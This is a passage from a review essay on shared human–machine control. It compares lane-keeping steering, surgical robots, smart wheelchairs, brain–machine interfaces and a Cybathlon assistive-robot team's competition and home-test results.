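The four systems have the same role and mediation, so only the other two dimensions separate them. Those dimensions show that the driver and the lane-keeping motor respond to each other, whereas PossessedHand cannot detect what the learner is trying to do.

These dimensions also group designs that go by different names. Some games correct a player's aim, and some wheelchairs correct their user's steering. In both, the machine supervises, interprets the command and steps in. Cimolino and Graham therefore suggest that wheelchair users may, like players, find the help useful but potentially intrusive. This remains a guess, because many of the wheelchair studies they surveyed did not include disabled users.

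The dimensions don't capture how strongly the machine acts or how control shifts over time. A gentle motor and a stiff one can have the same description, although a driver can easily overpower only the gentle one. The Pittsburgh arm gets a single row even though its user's share of control falls from 99% to almost nothing during one reach, and a training robot would get the same row on the first day of training as on the last. The dimensions also leave out what happens when the machine fails.

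Classifying systems also takes judgement. Cimolino and Graham list one robot arm as "independent", meaning that neither party influences the other, but elsewhere they say it predicts which object its operator is trying to grab. By their definitions, that sounds more like "interpreted". Two researchers could easily classify the same machine differently, so it would help to know how often researchers agree when they classify systems separately.

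The two schemes cover more together than either does alone, but anyone comparing two systems would still have to add the numbers that matter most to authority: how hard the machine pushes, how long the person has to respond, and how these change during the task.

### Methods that have moved

Some methods have turned up in several fields, though it is often unclear whether designers borrowed them or invented them again.

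A lane-keeping motor that acts only when the car strays works much like a surgical boundary. In the steering experiment where the motor failed before a bend, drivers with this kind of help recovered about as well as drivers who had steered manually throughout. But according to Petermeijer's summary in Gibo's tutorial, continuous guidance gave better lane keeping, lower perceived workload and more satisfaction. The boundary may have done less well in the car partly because a surgeon can cut anywhere inside the planned region, while a driver near the edge of the lane has less room for error than one in the middle.

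Abbink and colleagues also cite a car that blends the driver's steering with a computer's to stay inside a "safe envelope". This is closer to a hard boundary, but the driver would not feel the edge as a surgeon does, because the car mixes the two inputs.

Help that depends on the machine's confidence is common in brain–machine interfaces, and surgical researchers have tried something similar. Their software estimated the surgeon's intention from the pattern of movement and adapted the guidance to it. In 2018 Abbink and colleagues thought that such methods needed further work on design and testing. The peg-in-hole robot, which gave its operator more control as its own probability of failure rose, is more encouraging, but it handled a factory peg that keeps its shape, unlike soft tissue.

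Researchers applied the comparison with horse riding first in a flight simulator and then in simulated cars. The five drivers who stayed on the road when the automation failed in a bend were using a design that grew out of this comparison. Abbink and colleagues hope the approach could also build trust between learners and training devices, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The clearest case of borrowed equipment is the QuadStick, a mouth-operated joystick that people with limited movement use to play video games on ordinary consoles. The user of the Cybathlon robot controlled it with a QuadStick. The engineers had to fit the robot's nine directions of movement, its gripper and several modes onto one joystick, a few breath sensors and a button. The setup worked well enough for delicate jobs, although changing what the joystick controlled took a few seconds each time.

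### What a shared competition can compare

Cybathlon is an attempt at a shared test. In the 2024 robot race, every team had ten minutes to attempt the same ten tasks. Scheidemann and colleagues' team, from ETH Zurich, completed eight tasks in the final and finished third, behind two teams that completed nine. Over its three runs it completed nine different tasks, but never more than eight in one run. It skipped the door task every time because getting a user and two robots through the door would have taken about two minutes.

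Even with identical tasks, the results depended on the rules. The Zurich team sent one robot ahead while the user worked with the other. The official clock ran until the last robot had left, which gave the team a time of 68 seconds on the toothbrush task, the slowest of the four finalists. The user had moved on after 32 seconds, the fastest of the four. In the task of passing through a crowd, the official time was 19 seconds, but the user spent 105 seconds on it. The finalists also had different disabilities and used different controls, so the ranking compares whole teams, including their strategy and training, and cannot isolate the effect of how each robot shared the work.

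The team's later tests in the user's house are more informative. The manual controls worked there unchanged, but the race automation did not carry over because it relied on the tape marking the course and a map from the organisers. The engineers replaced it with software that built a labelled map of the house and took spoken requests. This system succeeded in 13 of 15 runs. One failure came from a misheard command and the other from an error in calculating where to go. The user and the robot took turns throughout, so the result concerns traded control. It also comes from a single person, who had trained for about 40 hours before the competition.

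### Channel, time and training

Three differences between the fields explain much of what fails to carry over. The first is how the machine communicates with the user. Designers of brain–machine interfaces cannot use the forces of haptic steering, but they can still show the user what the machine is about to do, for example by displaying its planned path.

The second difference is how much time there is to react. A surgical robot can propose several plans and wait for the surgeon to choose, or stop at a boundary while the surgeon checks the screen, but a car in the middle of a swerve has no time to do either. Likewise, the arguments for letting a car overrule its driver in the last second before a crash do not apply to an operation that the surgeon can pause.

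Finally, the fields differ in what designers can expect of the user. Cimolino and Graham found that wheelchair designers assume the user will make mistakes and let the machine reinterpret commands, while designers of surgical robots treat the surgeon as the final authority and correct only small imprecisions. In a surgical robot, the wheelchair's software might override an unusual but deliberate movement that the patient needed. The fields also differ in how much training they can require. Forty hours of practice is reasonable for someone who will use a robot every day for years, but a carmaker cannot ask that of everyone who buys a car with lane-keeping assistance.
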